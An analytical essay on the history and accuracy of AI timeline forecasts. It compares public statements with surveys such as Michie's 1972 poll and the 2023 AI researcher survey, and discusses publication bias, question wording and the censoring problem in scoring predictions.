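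By 2025, some models gave earlier dates than their makers did. In April 2025, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published the scenario *AI 2027* along with two versions of a timelines model. The two versions had medians of 2027 and 2028 for a superhuman coder, an AI better than the best human programmers. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, gave a personal median of 2030 to allow for mistakes in the model. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland wrote that 2030 now looked more accurate than the model's December 2028.

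Forecasters may adjust a model's dates in either direction. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) compares Lifland's opinions with a newer model's results. Lifland's date for full automation of coding was about a year and a half later than the model's. For AI that matches top experts at almost every cognitive task, Lifland's median was January 2035, about a year and a half earlier than the model's, because the model left out the automation of hardware research and of the wider economy.

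The date calculated with the group's simplest model still depends heavily on opinion. The model's main quantity is the speed-up AI gives programmers, minus one, which is assumed to double at a steady rate. Daniel Kokotajlo, another of the forecasters, estimated that AI already made programmers twice as fast, that the doubling time was five months, and that programmers would be twenty times as fast once AI could replace them. With these estimates, the quantity has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date in spring 2028.

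If we replace the current speed-up with 1.04, which Kokotajlo considered roughly a lower bound, the quantity starts at 0.04 and the wait becomes 44 months. If we keep the speed-up at two and shorten the doubling time to three and a half months, the wait is 15 months. Kokotajlo was encouraged that models using revenue and the length of coding tasks gave almost the same date as this approach. But the forecasters chose the inputs themselves and acknowledged they might have unconsciously favoured values that confirmed their existing views.

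Judgments from larger groups still vary widely. In February 2026, Metaculus forecasters gave a median date of 2033 for AGI and a 25% chance of AGI by 2029, according to 80,000 Hours. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel when AI would complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% reliability. The median answers were 2030 for experts, 2028 for superforecasters and 2037 for the public.

A simple trend gives a much earlier date. METR's May 2026 result of 3.1 hours was about double the institute's 1.5-hour baseline, and reaching eight hours would take only another 1.4 doublings. The experts' answer implies that each doubling would take about three years, the superforecasters' about a year and a half, and the public's about eight years. Some caution was reasonable, because the AI Futures Project considers the model METR tested to be above the long-term trend. Even so, progress would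 have to slow sharply for the experts' date to be right.

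## Do public statements give earlier dates than surveys?

Surveys of AI researchers have tended to give later dates for human-level AI than public statements by similar people. AI Impacts compared seven groups of survey respondents with the edited dataset and estimated the difference at roughly a decade. A likely reason is that people who publish forecasts volunteer them, rather than answering when asked as survey respondents do. However, the comparison is weaker than it looks, partly because the wording of a survey question can move the median by much more than ten years.

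### Who bothers to publish a date?

People are more likely to state an opinion when they think others don't hold it. AI Impacts gives the example that "homeopathy works" gets more Google hits than "homeopathy doesn't work", which probably doesn't reflect what most people believe. Someone with an ordinary opinion about AI has little reason to write a book about it. This effect alone wouldn't make public forecasts too early, because a person who expects AI in a thousand years also has something surprising to say.

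Public statements motivated by worry about AI tend to give early dates, because someone who expects AI in ten years has more reason to talk about its dangers than someone who expects it in a hundred. Publishers are probably also more interested in more alarming books. People who expect no AI by the date under discussion often say nothing. Optimists are more likely to enter the field, but that affects surveys of researchers as well as their public statements.

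Cautious views can also disappear when people repeat a story. Writers often quote the most dramatic date in Darrach's 1970 *Life* article, the estimate of three to eight years that he attributed to Minsky. Muehlhauser points out that, in the same article, Darrach wrote that other AI researchers commonly said fifteen years and that many computer scientists dismissed talk of computer autonomy as "cybernetic hoopla". Darrach's reporting was unreliable, so these remarks are poor evidence of what people thought at the time.

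Even if nobody exaggerates, a twofold difference in willingness to publish could make the median public statement about nine years earlier than the median private estimate. Suppose that researchers' private estimates follow a smooth curve with a median of 30 years and 22% of them above 75 years, as in the edited dataset. If those who expect AI within 30 years are twice as likely to publish as the rest, they make two thirds of the public statements, and the median of those statements is about 21 years.

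The history of AI suggests a reason for later dates to get more publicity, although AI Impacts knew of no compelling one unless the dates were so distant as to be surprising. At a panel discussion in 1984, senior AI scientists reminded colleagues of earlier failed predictions and warned against raising expectations again. The moderator, Drew McDermott, spoke of "deep unease" among experienced researchers and feared an "AI winter", a collapse in support for the field. Researchers therefore had a professional reason to keep quiet if they privately expected human-level AI soon, so publication bias may have favoured early dates less strongly in the 1980s, or even favoured late ones.

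### Why are surveys less affected?

Survey respondents don't need a surprising opinion to take part. They usually agree to participate before they see the questions, and a question about human-level AI may be one of many. Answering takes much less effort than writing a book, so people with no strong views may respond for an unrelated reason, such as payment. Most surveys are anonymous, so respondents can't use them to get publicity. An analyst can also check whether the organisers recorded answers of "later" and "never".

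AI Impacts adds that a much larger share of people answer surveys than volunteer predictions in prominent places. Selection should therefore bias surveys less, but it can still affect them. If researchers who expect AI within 30 years were 20% more likely to respond than the others, the median in the example above would fall from 30 years to between 26 and 27. The bias could be worse in a survey as demanding as Karger and colleagues', which very few of the invited experts completed.

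### Seven surveys compared with similar statements

AI Impacts matched each survey to predictors of the same kind in the edited dataset. Where a survey covered two kinds of people, AI Impacts gave a range between the two groups' medians. AGI-09 and AI@50 are conferences, FHI is the Future of Humanity Institute, and the other surveys are named after the people who ran them.

| Survey | Main participants | Median of similar statements | Median in the survey | Difference in years |
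|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kruel | AI researchers | 2051 | 2062 | +11 |
| Kruel | AGI researchers | 2033 | 2031 | −2 |
| AGI-09 | AGI researchers | 2033 | 2040 | +7 |
| FHI | AGI researchers and others | 2033–2062 | 2050 | in range |
| Klein | Others and futurists | 2030–2062 | 2050 | in range |
| AI@50 | AI researchers and others | 2051–2062 | 2056 | in range |
| Bainbridge | Others | 2062 | 2085 | +23 |

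AI Impacts describes the gap as "on the order of a decade" on its page about the dataset and as "less than a decade" on its page about publication bias. It shows no calculation for either, but both fit the table. The four numerical differences average just under ten years. If the three surveys in range are counted as zero, the average of all seven is between five and six years.

Counting these three as zero is generous, because the ranges are wide. If nearly everyone in the FHI survey had been an AGI researcher, the comparison date for the statements would be 2033, 17 years earlier than the survey's. If nearly everyone had belonged to the "other" group, it would be 2062, 12 years later than the survey's. AI Impacts says it looked only briefly into who took part in each survey and intended only a rough estimate.

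The largest difference, for Bainbridge's survey, depends on a few people's predictions. AI Impacts used 2062 as the median for "other" predictors, but elsewhere on the same page it gives 2101 for the six who made predictions since 2000. It may have used a different set of people for the comparison. With 2101, the survey's predicted date would be 16 years earlier than that of similar statements instead of 23 years later, and the average of the four numerical differences would fall from almost ten years to zero.

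A more basic problem is that AI Impacts includes Kruel's interviews on both sides of the comparison, acknowledging that they fall somewhere between statements and surveys. By its counts, Kruel's interviewees appear to make up 10 of the 13 AGI researchers and 13 of the 16 other AI researchers in the dataset since 2000. The first two rows of the table therefore mostly compare people with themselves. The AGI-09 row mainly compares people who answered questions at a conference with people who answered Kruel's questions by email or online. Very few of the AI researchers in this comparison had volunteered a date.

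This overlap also makes the eleven-year difference for AI researchers fragile. Adding three early forecasts to those of thirteen interviewees moves the median from the interviewees' seventh-earliest date to between their fifth and sixth. Excluding Kruel's interviews from the statements would remove the overlap but leave only three AGI researchers and three other AI researchers.

The coding of statements, by contrast, could make the gap in the table smaller than the real one. A minPY can be much later than the speaker's real 50% date, whereas survey respondents more often gave that date itself. It is reasonable to expect some publication bias, since many incentives favor it, but these seven comparisons can't establish its size.

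### Michie's survey of 1972

A much older survey gives a stronger reason to distrust public statements as a record of opinion. In *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, published in *Nature*, Michie (1973) reported a 1972 poll of 67 British and American computer scientists "working in, or close to, the machine intelligence field". Michie wrote that there was no objective basis for predicting the field's progress, so one could only sample subjective opinion.

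Respondents estimated the number of years until a computing system would show intelligence at the adult human level. They also gave dates for significant industrial benefits, and for contributions from machine intelligence to the study of the brain and vice versa, so a scientist who thought human-level AI was very distant still had reasons to take part. About half of those who answered rated the risk that intelligent machines would eventually take over human affairs as "negligible", most of the others as "substantial", and a few as "overwhelming".

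Respondents seem to have had only five options for the date, including 20 years, 50 years and more than 50 years. AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* describes the answers as roughly evenly divided between these three. It also says that almost all respondents expected to wait more than 20 years, which is hard to reconcile with the 27% who expected human-level AI in 20 years or less.

The median answer was the 50-year option. Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, points out that people who would have said 35 years may have rounded up. If the answers between 20 and 50 years were spread evenly, the median would be about 42 years, or 2014. Either way, the typical respondent was less optimistic than the people who made the famous early predictions.

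Grace also found that Armstrong and Sotala's dataset, which treated the survey as a single prediction, apparently contained it twice, because someone had separately entered a paper that reprinted the results. Without those entries, Grace counted eleven predictions from before 1980, while about six times as many people had answered Michie's question. After AI Impacts edited the dataset, only six early statements remained, about one for every eleven people in the survey.

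The table compares three ways of combining the survey with those six statements, all of which put AI less than thirty years away. The last row uses Muehlhauser's percentages to estimate how many respondents gave each answer.

| What we count | Forecasts | Less than 30 years | More than 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six public statements | 6 | 100% | 0% |
| Statements, with the survey as one entry | 7 | 86% | 0% |
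| Statements, with each respondent as one entry | 73 | 33% to 62% | 38% |

In the last row, the share expecting AI in less than thirty years is uncertain because we don't know exactly when people in the middle group expected it. Entering the survey as one prediction hides its most cautious answers. Nobody in the second row expects to wait more than fifty years, although 28 of the 67 scientists surveyed did.

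Timing could explain part of the contrast. The most famous optimistic statements were made between 1957 and 1970, and Muehlhauser concludes from histories of the field that most researchers had begun to recognise how hard the problem was by the early to mid-1970s. A poll in 1960 might have produced earlier dates. The people polled may also have been more sceptical than AI researchers in general, since some worked only "close to" the field. Michie gave no response rate and little detail about the method, and it is unclear whether he ran the poll himself.

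Grace accepts that AI researchers may have been extremely optimistic at the very beginning. But Michie's survey suggests that they moved to something like modern expectations fairly quickly, and didn't predict "twenty years" every year after the Dartmouth conference. The six public statements would not have shown this.

### How much does the question matter?

Surveys avoid some of the selection in public statements, but the answers depend heavily on the question. In the 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, published in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* in October 2025, the organisers asked about the same broad event in two ways. Some respondents estimated when unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, while others estimated when machines could do the same for every occupation. The organisers told both groups to consider when this would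 be feasible, not when employers would adopt it.

The occupation question gave a much later median date, as it had in earlier rounds of the survey.

| Survey year | All tasks | All occupations | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* explains that an occupation is either a complicated task or a collection of tasks, so a machine that could do every task should be able to do every occupation, or come close. The organisers don't know why the answers to the task and occupation questions differ so much. Only the task question asked people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before the occupation question, respondents had to estimate when truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated, and then think of a job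 that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about the hardest cases may have made full automation seem further away.

In another change of wording, half of the respondents gave the years by which they thought an event had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of happening. The rest gave the chance of the event happening within certain numbers of years, such as 10, 20 and 40. For machines that can do every task, the combined 50% date was 17 years away with the first wording and 34 years away with the second.

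*How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) shows that the effect is just as clear in the raw answers. When asked for the year with a 50% chance, respondents gave a median answer of 20 years ahead, but when asked for the chance within 20 years, they gave a median of only 30%. The median chance reached 50% at 40 years.

This could distort any comparison between surveys and public statements. People who volunteer a forecast usually name a year, as respondents to the first version did. Comparing their dates with answers to the second version might therefore show a gap of nearly two decades, even if the two groups had the same opinions and nobody had an incentive to publish an early date.

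Publicity can also affect which results readers see after a survey is finished. Adamczewski found evidence that other writers had reported the result for tasks far more widely than the much later result for occupations. The survey's organisers had given both results equal prominence, but the 2047 date for tasks was more exciting.

Adamczewski combined the two questions, changed the method of aggregation, and obtained a median of 2073. The organisers had averaged the respondents' probabilities for each year. Adamczewski took the median probability instead, though he has very low confidence that this is an improvement. He recommends giving two dates instead of one, 2048 for a 20% chance of full automation and 2103 for an 80% chance. Even these dates don't show how much researchers disagree, since the middle half of their probabilities for 2048 ranged from 1% to 60%.

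### Newer surveys

AI Impacts has since repeated the survey, and its October 2025 *FAQ* lists the 2024 round as the fourth, with results forthcoming. Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) reports that the 2024 round reached over 1,000 researchers, whose median date for AI solving an open mathematical problem of Millennium Prize difficulty was about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked AI solution to the Millennium Prize problem on the equations of fluid flow. A broad survey can therefore represent researchers' opinions well and still give a date that is decades too late.

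The most recent large comparison of expert and superforecaster dates comes from the Forecasting Research Institute, which surveyed its panel in April and May 2026. Its definition of AGI is narrower than definitions that cover every task or every occupation. A commercially available system has to outperform professionals at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Panel members forecast when more than half of the panel would agree that such a system exists.

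The panel's median dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert gave an 80% chance. Without that assumption, AGI reaches a 50% chance in the year when the conditional probability is 62.5%, because 80% of 62.5% is 50%. The experts' median dates were 2050 for a 50% conditional chance and 2065 for 75%, so the unconditional date is around 2057 or 2058. This is approximate because it combines medians from separate questions, but a reader who sees only "2050" could easily miss the difference.

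### Do laboratory leaders still give earlier dates?

Prominent public statements still give earlier dates than surveys, and the raw difference is now around twenty years. A table in *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) lists 2026–2027 for Anthropic's Dario Amodei, based on interviews in 2025. About a year later, the Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave a median of 2050.

Some early dates have also come from outside the laboratories. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, discusses the *State of AI Report 2026*, in which the investor Nathan Benaich published nine predictions for the following year. The last was "AGI 2027". Lee points out that Benaich didn't define AGI, whereas the Forecasting Research Institute defined it before asking for a date. Part of the 23-year difference between 2027 and 2050 could therefore come from different ideas of what counts as AGI.

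Unlike most of the early forecasters in the dataset, company leaders have an incentive to predict early dates, which can help them attract investors, customers and staff. *The Economist* suggested that some of the grandest claims "may be made with at least one eye on marketing" (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2025). Leaders may also sincerely expect AGI soon, both because people who expect it have a good reason to start or join an AI company and because leaders can see unreleased models.

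People who collect these public statements select among them again. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) is a website that records "the loudest public predictions about AI", including Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. The collection is useful for holding prominent people to account, but we can't use it to learn what a typical company leader expects, because it probably leaves out cautious forecasts.

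Many public statements also describe an early possibility, not a 50% date. *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, November 2026) reported that experts thought superintelligent AI might arrive "as soon as next year". In the 2023 survey, researchers' combined forecast gave a 10% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2027, and a 50% chance by 2047. Someone who agreed with that forecast could truthfully say that such machines might arrive by 2027. Superintelligence is an even higher standard, but people can confuse "might" with "probably will" there too.

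Publicity can't explain every early date either. Sarma and colleagues found in early 2026 that prediction markets and models based on trends in computing power gave central estimates in the 2030s. Many of those forecasters have no AI product to sell, yet their dates are still a decade or more earlier than the surveys' medians. Differences in definitions, knowledge and interest in AI probably explain part of the gap too.

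Nobody has repeated AI Impacts' matched comparison for these forecasts. A fair version would survey laboratory leaders and their senior staff anonymously, with the same definition and wording, and compare their answers with their public statements. Murphy and colleagues found only small differences between the answers of people in industry and those of other experts on their panel, which suggests that the leaders' public dates may not be typical of their industry. But the panel's questions were not all about AGI, and most respondents were not heads of companies.

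Earlier dates are not necessarily less accurate. Todd compared several groups' forecasts with events over the eighteen months to October 2026, and found that company leaders had been slightly too optimistic, while AI experts and superforecasters had expected slower progress than occurred. Events that leaders had predicted within six months typically took six to eighteen months. Leaders' incentives may have made their dates too early, but surveys of people with less at stake were often less accurate.

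## Can these datasets show how accurate AI forecasters are?

By 2012, fifteen of the 95 predictions in the original dataset had failed: their dates had passed without human-level AI. Most were from before the "AI winter" of the 1980s and 1990s. Armstrong and Sotala plotted how far ahead these fifteen forecasters had looked, and found an "uncanny similarity" between this chart and their charts for experts and non-experts. They concluded that recent forecasters could well be repeating the errors of earlier ones. If this were true, we could judge a current forecast without waiting for its date to pass.

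In *AI timeline predictions*, Armstrong noted that the main difference was that the failed predictions included no very long waits, since nobody in the collection had predicted one before the 1990s. He accepted that modern experts might be right this time, but thought it unlikely.

The 15 failed predictions are too few to show that failed predictions resemble the 80 open ones. With samples of this size, a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test would detect a difference only if the two cumulative curves were about 38 percentage points apart. Four of the 15 could be I. J. Good's, so they may not be 15 separate opinions.

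AI Impacts objected that the comparison was wrong in principle. A prediction can only fail once its date has passed, so the failures are mostly short-range predictions made long ago. In AI Impacts' example, people have spent thirty years making equal numbers of predictions for ten, twenty and thirty years ahead. If, for instance, they made one prediction of each length in 1980, 1990 and 2000, then by the end of 2010 all three ten-year predictions would have failed, but only two of the twenty-year predictions and one of the thirty-year predictions.

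The whole collection could have the same 3:2:1 ratio as the failures only if forecasters in 2010 predicted quite differently from earlier ones. For example, six could say ten years, three could say twenty and none could say thirty. A close match between failed predictions and all predictions would therefore suggest that forecasters had changed, which is the opposite of what Armstrong and Sotala inferred.

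The distortion would be small if the groups of forecasters were a century apart, because even one group's thirty-year predictions would have failed before the next group began. But in the real dataset, the typical wait until a predicted date and the gaps between predictions are both around twenty years. AI Impacts' direct comparison of predictions from before and after 2000 is a better test of whether forecasters changed, though its samples are also small.

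### Ten invented predictions

The same problem, known as censoring, affects any attempt to score the dataset. Until people agree that human-level AI has arrived, a prediction that it will come by a certain year can be proved wrong but not right. The table shows how ten invented predictions would have scored in 2012 and at the end of 2026, assuming human-level AI has not arrived by then. The last column shows how far off each would be if human-level AI arrived in 2030.

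| Year made | Predicted date | Score in 2012 | Score in 2026 | Error if AI arrives in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 1980 | failed | failed | 50 years too early |
| 1970 | 2000 | failed | failed | 30 years too early |
| 1985 | 2005 | failed | failed | 25 years too early |
| 1995 | 2010 | failed | failed | 20 years too early |
| 2000 | 2020 | open | failed | 10 years too early |
| 2004 | 2024 | open | failed | 6 years too early |
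| 2010 | 2025 | open | failed | 5 years too early |
| 1990 | 2040 | open | open | 10 years too late |
| 2005 | 2045 | open | open | 15 years too late |
| 2010 | 2110 | open | open | 80 years too late |

We could have settled four of the ten predictions in 2012, and we can settle seven by the end of 2026. Every settled prediction has failed. This 100% failure rate does not measure the forecasters' skill, since no other result was possible. The failed predictions look short-sighted only because the longer predictions have not had time to fail. The median wait is 20 years for the failed predictions and 50 for the open ones.

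If AI arrives in 2030, the two most accurate predictions in the table will be 2025 and 2024, which already count as failures, and the least accurate will be 2110, which will never have counted as a failure.

Reverse predictions have the opposite problem. A prediction that AI will not exist by 2020 is proved right in 2020 unless AI has arrived by then, so a sceptic who makes such a prediction every year will have a perfect record until AI arrives.

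In 2015, Grace observed that almost three quarters of the predictions in Michie's 1972 survey had not yet been shown wrong. Only the 27% of respondents who expected human-level AI within 20 years had missed their date. In 2022 the deadline also passed for the 32% who had said 20 to 50 years. If human-level AI had not arrived by then, the share of wrong predictions rose to about 59%, although nobody had changed their forecast, and the remaining respondents were right that it would take more than 50 years.

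Medical researchers also face censoring when some patients are still alive at the end of a study. They can use data from the patients who have died to estimate how long the others will live. This doesn't work for AI predictions because they all concern the same event. Until it happens, we can't measure the error of any prediction, so we can't learn whether, for example, long predictions tend to be more accurate than short ones.

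### How many dates have passed?

In the edited dataset, the 18 forecasters from before 2000 had a median date of 2024, according to AI Impacts. At least nine of their dates have therefore passed, and probably ten or eleven.

For the 41 forecasters since 2000, the median predicted date is 2042. Many of them made their predictions around 2011, so those who expected AI within 15 years gave dates that have passed. The smooth curve that matches the edited dataset's waiting times puts about 28% of predictions within 15 years, or eleven of the 41. The curve probably overstates the number of very short waits, so the real number could be as low as five. In total, roughly 15 to 22 of the 59 dates have passed, or between a quarter and just over a third.

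Between 15 and 47 of the predictions in the original dataset have failed so far. Fifteen had failed by 2012, and at most 47 of Armstrong's 95 predicted dates fall before the median, 2030.

The older dates have clearly failed. Boys Who Cried AI, a website that marks predictions as open or closed, has closed the roboticist Hans Moravec's prediction of computers with humanlike abilities by around 2010 and the science-fiction author Vernor Vinge's prediction for 2023. According to the site, Moravec was right about the growth of hardware but wrong about what it could do. The site also counts the "three to eight years" of the 1970 *Life* article against Minsky, who denied having said it, so a scorer can also attribute a failed prediction to the wrong person.

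### Has human-level AI arrived?

Whether a forecast of human-level AI in the 2020s was right depends on what the forecaster meant by the term. AI systems can now do some things better than any person. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he found with the company's AI, Claude. Armstrong and Sotala had used the hypothesis as an example of an unpredictable insight. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) certifies that the proof is correct. AI agents also often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

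However, the same generation of models still does some ordinary professional work badly. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks drawn from its own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees on any task. The models tended to reuse existing ideas, rely on their first attempts and miss the most important findings.

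The same prediction can be nearly right on one definition of AI and badly wrong on another. Kruel's definition covered only scientific and technical work, and someone could argue that AI met it in 2026. His interviewees' median of 2035 would then be nine years too late, and a prediction of 2025 would be only one year too early. AI has not yet passed Nilsson's test, which requires it to do 80% of human jobs, so on that test a prediction of 2025 is too early by an unknown number of years.

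Forecasters also disagree about how long the rest will take. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects AI to match the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier that year, Patel would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away, and AI's rapid progress in mathematics was a major reason Patel's view changed. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a discussion Patel published the same month, the researcher Ege Erdil gave a median of 2040 for full automation.

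The medians of the historical datasets, from 2030 to 2037 depending on the coding, fall between these two dates. Agreement with current forecasts does not show that the forecasters of 2012 were accurate, and the three sets of dates concern different events. Patel's standard is the best expert in every field, Erdil's covers all human work, and many predictors in the datasets meant a machine comparable to an ordinary person. Someone who expects AI to match the best experts by 2030 presumably expects it to match ordinary people sooner.

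Patel's change of mind also makes it unclear which date to score. Under AI Impacts' ten-year rule, only one of Patel's 2026 views could enter the dataset, so Patel's eventual track record would depend on which one the editors kept.

### Scoring smaller milestones

We can check forecasters' accuracy before human-level AI arrives if they also make predictions about smaller achievements. A reader of Armstrong's 2012 post suggested checking predictions about chess, driving and the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, and giving more weight to people who had been right. Another reader doubted that there were enough old predictions about anything except chess, and expected the contest between people and computers at Go to be over by about 2030. The program AlphaGo defeated Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, in 2016.

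In *Through a Glass Darkly*, an article in the magazine *Asterisk*, Alexander (2023) scored the 2016 survey by Grace and colleagues, which asked about 32 milestones, including folding laundry, transcribing speech and writing a high school history essay. He compared the median year respondents gave for a 50% chance of success on each milestone with the year in which AI succeeded.

By his count, the researchers' dates were too early for six milestones and too late for six others, so they were not consistently optimistic or pessimistic. They correctly predicted 2023 for the history essay and 2019 for poker good enough to win the World Series. Their one serious miss was the video game Angry Birds, as they had been 90% sure that AI would beat the best human players by then.

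This balance is uncertain. Alexander describes the grading as hard and subjective, and his tables are inconsistent. The first gives dates of success for eleven milestones, but a later one marks two of them, transcribing speech and building a 3D model from a video, as not yet achieved. Both are among the six counted as earlier than predicted, so only four came early according to the later table. The dates in the first table also seem to show seven or eight milestones that were late or overdue, rather than six.

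Judges can disagree about whether AI has reached a milestone. *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 expert survey on progress in AI* is a separate grading of the same milestones, and one commenter on it wanted to count AI as able to explain its moves in a game. Part of the evidence was a chess match in which ChatGPT explained its moves well but later began making impossible ones. Alexander also counted this milestone as achieved, four years sooner than the researchers had predicted. A stricter judge would not count it among the four or six early successes.

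The survey worded each question in two ways, which also makes accuracy harder to judge. For one image-classification task, respondents gave a 50% chance of success by around 2020 under one wording and by 2026 under the other. A success in 2021 was therefore either slightly late or five years early, depending on which answer we score.

Censoring affects milestones too. When Alexander published the article in June 2023, half of the 32 predictions were still open. One was that AI would prove theorems worthy of a top mathematics journal in 2066. AI has now done this, forty years sooner than the researchers expected, but nobody could have counted the prediction as a mistake in 2023. Another nine milestones have a predicted date of 2026, including assembling any Lego set and beating the best human runners in a five-kilometre race, so the overall score will soon change again.

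When the same organisers repeated the questions in 2022, Alexander graded the answers within a year. The earliest predicted date was still 2024, so milestones could come early but could not yet be late. Nine came sooner than predicted, which made the researchers seem much less accurate than in the earlier survey. This censoring made them look too pessimistic. Censoring has the opposite effect in the historical datasets, where it makes people look too optimistic.

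Some of the 2022 mistakes were real, however. Respondents predicted 2027 for the poker milestone, which AI had reached in 2019. ChatGPT came out three months after the survey and achieved five milestones that respondents had expected to take between four and ten years. Their predicted order for the milestones also had a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 with the actual order.

Alexander suggests that the good result in 2016 may have been partly luck. Suppose people always say "six years" about a problem that seems hard but solvable. If AI solves it in 2023, people who predicted 2022 when asked in 2016 will look well informed, and people who predicted 2028 when asked in 2022 will look foolish, though both groups followed the same habit. In the real surveys, which were six years apart, the predicted dates changed by a median of three years, halfway between no change and the six-year change this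 habit would produce. One accurate date is therefore weak evidence of skill, and a better test would be whether forecasters moved their dates in the right direction as evidence came in.

Metaculus has a longer record on short-term questions. Alexander reports an analysis of 1,373 yes-or-no questions, 56 of them about AI, that compared Metaculus's forecasts with Laplace's rule. The forecasts beat the rule by 1.25 points on all questions and by 0.88 points on the AI questions. The smaller advantage on AI questions could mean that AI is harder to forecast, or only that Metaculus asked harder questions about it.

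### Grading predictions as they fall due

The blogger jessicata posts a yearly list of AI predictions on LessWrong and grades earlier ones when their dates arrive. Of the eleven graded predictions about 2025 in that year's list, nine were false or probably false, one was partly right, and one was correct. The correct one came from Gary Marcus, a critic of current AI, who predicted that no system would solve more than four of a set of difficult tasks by the end of the year.

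Eight of the nine incorrect predictions overestimated AI. The ninth was jessicata's own 2023 prediction that AI would still fail in 2025 at some word puzzles that are easy for people. Jessicata later admitted to having underestimated AI's progress. The list is a convenience sample, and jessicata warns that people who make notable predictions about the near future are more likely to expect impressive results.

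A grade of "false" also doesn't show how close a prediction was, so a prediction that is wrong by a year gets the same grade as one that is wrong by fifty. Two predictions for 2025 were wrong by about a year. One person predicted a score of 75% on Humanity's Last Exam, a difficult test covering many subjects, by the end of 2025. The best score at the time of grading was 37.2%. Less than a year later, Anthropic reported 74.2% for one of its models in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Another person gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025. No AI did so that year, but a different OpenAI model solved the problem on fluid flow in September 2026.

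The Brier score is more informative when a forecaster gives a probability. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. The 60% forecast scores 0.36, compared with 0.25 for someone who said 50% and 0.01 for someone who said 10%. Averaged over many predictions, people score better when their confidence matches how often they are right. Few statements in the historical datasets include a probability, so we could not calculate the score for most of those forecasters even if we knew when AI would arrive.

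Vague wording remains a problem in the newer collections. In 2025 Dario Amodei said that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months. Jessicata graded this false "in the relevant sense", arguing that the number of lines is not a relevant measure. A reader replied that counting lines was a natural way to measure code and probably what Amodei had meant. Jessicata had also entered 2035 for a prediction about the ten years after transformative AI arrives, a period with no fixed date, and replaced the entry after another reader pointed this out.

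Some forecasts on the list were too cautious. In 2025 OpenAI wrote that it expected AI to make "very small discoveries" in 2026, and that it was fairly confident of more significant ones in 2028 and beyond. Its own system's solution to the fluid-flow problem was far more than a very small discovery. The 2028 part is harder to call wrong, because OpenAI did not rule out significant discoveries before then.

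Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines* (2026) lists one failed prediction from each of 23 people, made between 1950 and 2025. All but one expected AI too soon. The list contains only missed deadlines, so it can't show how often forecasters are right. A list of only the cases in which AI advanced faster than predicted, such as the prediction of top-level mathematics in 2066, could make forecasters look consistently too pessimistic.

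Collecting many predictions from the same person is a better approach, because one lucky or bad guess then has less effect on the forecaster's reputation. AI Prophecy Index (2025) tracks 22 forecasts each by the researchers Carl Shulman and Leopold Aschenbrenner, and 12 by Ajeya Cotra. Luu's *futurist predictions* reviewed the records of well-known futurists and found that the less accurate ones often used a few apparent successes to promote their next predictions. The relatively accurate ones had a deep understanding of their subject and tended to learn from their mistakes.

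### Can scattered dates still be informative?

If two people predict 2030 and 2080 for the same event, at least one of them is wrong by 25 years or more, whenever it happens. AI Impacts accepts for this reason that many individual AI predictions are wrong by decades, but argues that the predictions may still be quite informative when taken together.

For example, if AI arrives in 2030, the ten invented predictions are wrong by 25 years on average. But their median, 2022, is only eight years too early, because some predictions are too early and others too late.

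Errors that everybody shares don't cancel in this way. If general enthusiasm had made all ten people choose a date ten years earlier, they would disagree as much as before, but the median would be 18 years too early. Shared errors are likely in the real dataset because many of the forecasters knew each other or read the same arguments. A larger dataset doesn't necessarily help. The AI Impacts (2015) database had 1,300 predictions, including survey responses, but 888 came from one informal online poll.

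Armstrong and Sotala concluded that there were strong grounds for "dramatically increasing the uncertainty" in any AI timeline prediction. Two of their four reasons are flawed, because the comparison of experts with non-experts relied on a misread column and the comparison with failed predictions did not account for censoring. Their other two reasons are sound: forecasters disagree by decades and get almost no feedback. These justify much wider ranges, but they don't show that the forecasts are worthless.

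AI Impacts also questions how much we can conclude from experts' generally poor record at prediction. Experts predicted the existence of the Higgs boson and can predict the results of chemical reactions, so how well they can predict AI depends on how predictable AI is. AI Impacts found only weak evidence that AI predictions are less informative than predictions in other messy fields, though it had not measured how accurate predictions in those fields are. Grace did not trust the AI predictions "a huge amount", partly because most seemed to be gut reactions, but expected them to be somewhat informative and knew of few better sources.

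These positions are compatible, because a reader can start from the median of many forecasts and still put a wide range around it. Alexander warns that people often widen the range on only one side. Those who expect AI to arrive late dismiss the forecasts as hype, while those who expect it early say experts are always taken by surprise. The record contains large errors in both directions. Moravec's date for humanlike computers was at least 13 years too early on any common definition, and the date researchers gave in 2016 for top-level mathematics was 40 years too late.
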